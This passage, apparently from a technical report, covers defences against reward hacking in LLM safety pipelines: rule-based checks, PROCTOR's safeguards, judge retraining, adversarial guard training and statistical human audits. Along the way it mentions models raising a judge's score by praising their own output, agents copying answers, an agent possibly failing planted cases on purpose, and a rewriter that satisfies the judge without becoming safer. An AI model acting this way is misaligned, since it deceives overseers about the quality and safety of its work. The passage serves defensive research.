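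Adding more entailment models may not help much. Kohli's nine judges were judging entailment, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs. About half of those errors were false contradictions, which would make a meaning check reject good rewrites, but some of the others could let bad ones through. People often disagreed about these sentence pairs too, so the error rate may be lower on clearer texts.

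Developers can reduce the risk by measuring whether rewrites preserve meaning, using a check that isn't used in training or retries. Simple rules can also compare the numbers, names and negations in the original and the rewrite. These rules would catch the rewrite that dropped "not" from the warning about mixing bleach with ammonia, but would miss one that made the warning too vague to be useful.

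### Fixed rules that overrule the judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how a model can learn to raise a judge's score by praising its own output. Its remedy is to base part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness. Because the check is ordinary code, reassuring wording can't affect it.

Wahi built a larger system of this kind, called PROCTOR, in response to the failures recorded in the field study of prompt optimisers. It has five safeguards:

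- **Sandboxes.** The agents under test run without tools or access to old results, so they can't look up the expected answers.
- **Separate roles.** One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a revision and a third, the auditor, reviews the draft. None of them can apply a change. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved revisions.
- **Mechanical checks.** Code limits the number of edits and examples, scans for instructions to read files or run commands, and tests whether the revised prompt still has the required format. A revision that fails is rejected even if the auditor approves it.
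- **Frozen holdouts.** The models that diagnose, draft and review never see the test cases. The coordinating agent records only the overall pass rate on them.
- **Planted cases.** Each test set includes a case that no honest analysis can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

After applying a revision, the system reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate has fallen. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Most other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to reveal anything but a large failure.

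Over about 50 rounds of revision, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six revisions had lowered the pass rate despite the auditor's approval, three contained forbidden instructions about tools, and two had too many examples. The other two cases were the incident in which a placeholder replaced a rubric and the one in which agents copied answers. These two are doubtful evidence for the finished system, because both happened in early versions and a person caught the placeholder.

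Wahi acknowledges that the safeguards have limits. The auditor is an LLM judge too. If it rejects a draft, the drafting model can try up to three times and keeps the objections, so it may learn to satisfy the auditor. The scan for tool instructions finds only the phrasings it was written to find, and an agent could get around the planted case by failing it on purpose. Three of the eleven kinds of failure have no mechanical safeguard, including the one in which a judge rates a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal contract term.

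A more basic gap is that, for tasks with free-form answers, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes. The rule for undoing a revision is fixed, but it uses a pass rate that depends on the judge, so a revision that fools the judge raises the pass rate and is kept.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code. Four rounds of changes to its rubric left it matching the reference ratings on 23 to 25 of 54 projects, compared with 25 at the start. Requiring it to write its reasons before its rating raised this to 28. The gain is small, and a model supplied 39 of the reference ratings, but the change takes almost no extra work.

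A safety pipeline can borrow several of these ideas, such as treating an unreadable verdict as unsafe and keeping test prompts away from the rewriter. It can also plant texts whose whole meaning is harmful, such as "I know where you live, and you'll regret this". No rewrite can make this threat harmless and preserve its meaning, so if one passes both the safety check and the meaning check, one of those checks has failed.

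### Retraining the judge on the rewriter's outputs

Optimisation often leads to texts unlike those the judge learned from. Developers can respond by adding such texts to the judge's training data. One round works as follows:

1. Run the rewriter against the current judge and save its outputs.
2. Have people label a sample, including many outputs that the judge passed with confidence.
3. Add the labels to the existing training data and retrain the judge.
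4. Restart the rewriter from its original version and optimise it against the new judge.

The labels have to come from outside the loop, because a judge that labels its own new training data will repeat its mistakes.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this cycle for general response quality. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million, and used a reward model with 7 billion in place of human raters. With each round, the small reward models' scores matched the large one's more closely, and response quality, as measured by the large model, improved. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

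Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest data or a sample. Restarting the language model each round was the most reliable choice, because a model that had already overoptimised often failed to recover with further training. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not clearly beat using the newest one.

Retraining the judge on adversarial examples also helps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) added about 1,000 such examples per round, and after two rounds its own attack no longer worked, though a different attack might still succeed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained against hardened reward models did better and moved less far from their starting behaviour. This held even for the most heavily hardened reward model, which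 did worse than the original on ordinary validation data. Accuracy on ordinary data can therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up under optimisation.

Guard classifiers seem to work better when trained on fresh examples than on a fixed collection. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guard trained against a continually updated attacker caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe items across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for one trained on a fixed set. Later guards also resisted earlier attacks.

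It is unknown whether the cycle eventually removes all exploitable errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a simplified contest between a generator and a reward model converges under certain conditions, but leaves open whether it is stable at large scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two models may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

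Training a guard only against the newest attacker could reopen weaknesses that older attackers had found, so Man and colleagues kept every earlier version of their attacker. They also tested each guard on harmless tasks, because otherwise the best strategy would have been to reject everything.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) updates a guard that is already in use. The current guard is the starting point for the next version and also a judge that helps filter the new training data. If the current guard confidently misses something harmful, the next version could miss it too, unless another part of the process catches the error.

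The developer has to retest the judge after any update. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98% of the items in each dataset. Their original rule for choosing a confidence threshold would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of only one or two items. They kept the old threshold, which still met their accuracy requirement.

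### Human audits of rewrites that passed

Automatic checks can all share a blind spot, so people also need to read a sample of the rewrites that the judge passed. Suppose they read 300, chosen at random, and find no harm. If 1% of all passed rewrites were harmful, the chance of this result would be

0.99^300 = 4.9%.

If reviewers find no harm in 300 random items, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful items is below 1%. One harmful item raises that limit to about 1.6%. In general, finding no harm in n random items puts the limit near 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 items.

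This calculation assumes that the items are independent and that reviewers recognise every harmful text. Rewrites of the same prompt tend to fail together, so it's better to sample one per prompt. If reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful texts, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The result also applies only to the system and traffic sampled.

When misses are rare, a random sample contains few or none of them. Stratified sampling divides the rewrites into groups and takes more from the groups most likely to contain harm. Suppose a judge passes 100,000 rewrites, and a held-out judge flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged rewrites and find 40 harmful, then read 300 of the others and find none. The estimated rate of harm is

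0.02 × (40/200) + 0.98 × (0/300) = 0.4%.

Each group counts according to its share of all the rewrites. Dividing 40 by the 500 rewrites that reviewers read would give 8%, which is 20 times too high.

Finding no harm in a sample of 300 unflagged rewrites still leaves room for a harm rate of up to 1%, or 980 harmful texts, more than twice the 400 estimated among the flagged ones. Stratified sampling is good at finding harmful rewrites that one judge missed and another flagged, but only a large enough sample of the unflagged rewrites can rule out a large number that both judges missed.

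Lee and colleagues used this approach in their audit of 200 responses. They estimated that 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 23%. Among the responses that both judges rated safe, the weighted estimate was 0.1%. For a rewriter, grouping by number of attempts is also useful, because the prompts that need the most retries are the most likely to end in a miss.

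### A procedure for testing a rewriter

The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Before optimisation, set aside test prompts that include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful and ordinary requests, in a range of topics and dialects. Add a few planted cases.
2. Run the complete system on these prompts with and without the rewriter, using the same number of candidates and retries as in real use.
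3. Score all the outputs with the training judge, two held-out judges and a meaning check that the rewriter has never trained against.
4. Have people label a stratified sample without knowing which system produced each output. They record whether it is harmful, whether it keeps the legitimate content, and whether the system refused or blanded out a harmless request.
5. Report the four results together, with their uncertainty, and repeat the test whenever the rewriter, the judge or the underlying model changes.

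These invented results show why all four are necessary:

| System | Average proxy safety score | Harmful requests that led to harm | Outputs that kept the legitimate content | Harmless requests refused or blanded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 0.71 | 8% | – | 4% |
| Rewriter A | 0.96 | 1% | 94% | 4% |
| Rewriter B | 0.96 | 7% | 93% | 4% |
| Rewriter C | 0.96 | 0.5% | 52% | 38% |

The proxy score is the same for all three rewriters, but only A is a clear improvement. B has mostly learned to satisfy the judge, and C avoids harm by removing content that users need. The harm column shows the rate over all harmful requests, including those the system refused. If the rate covered only released texts, a change in the number of refusals could change it even if the same number of users received harmful text.
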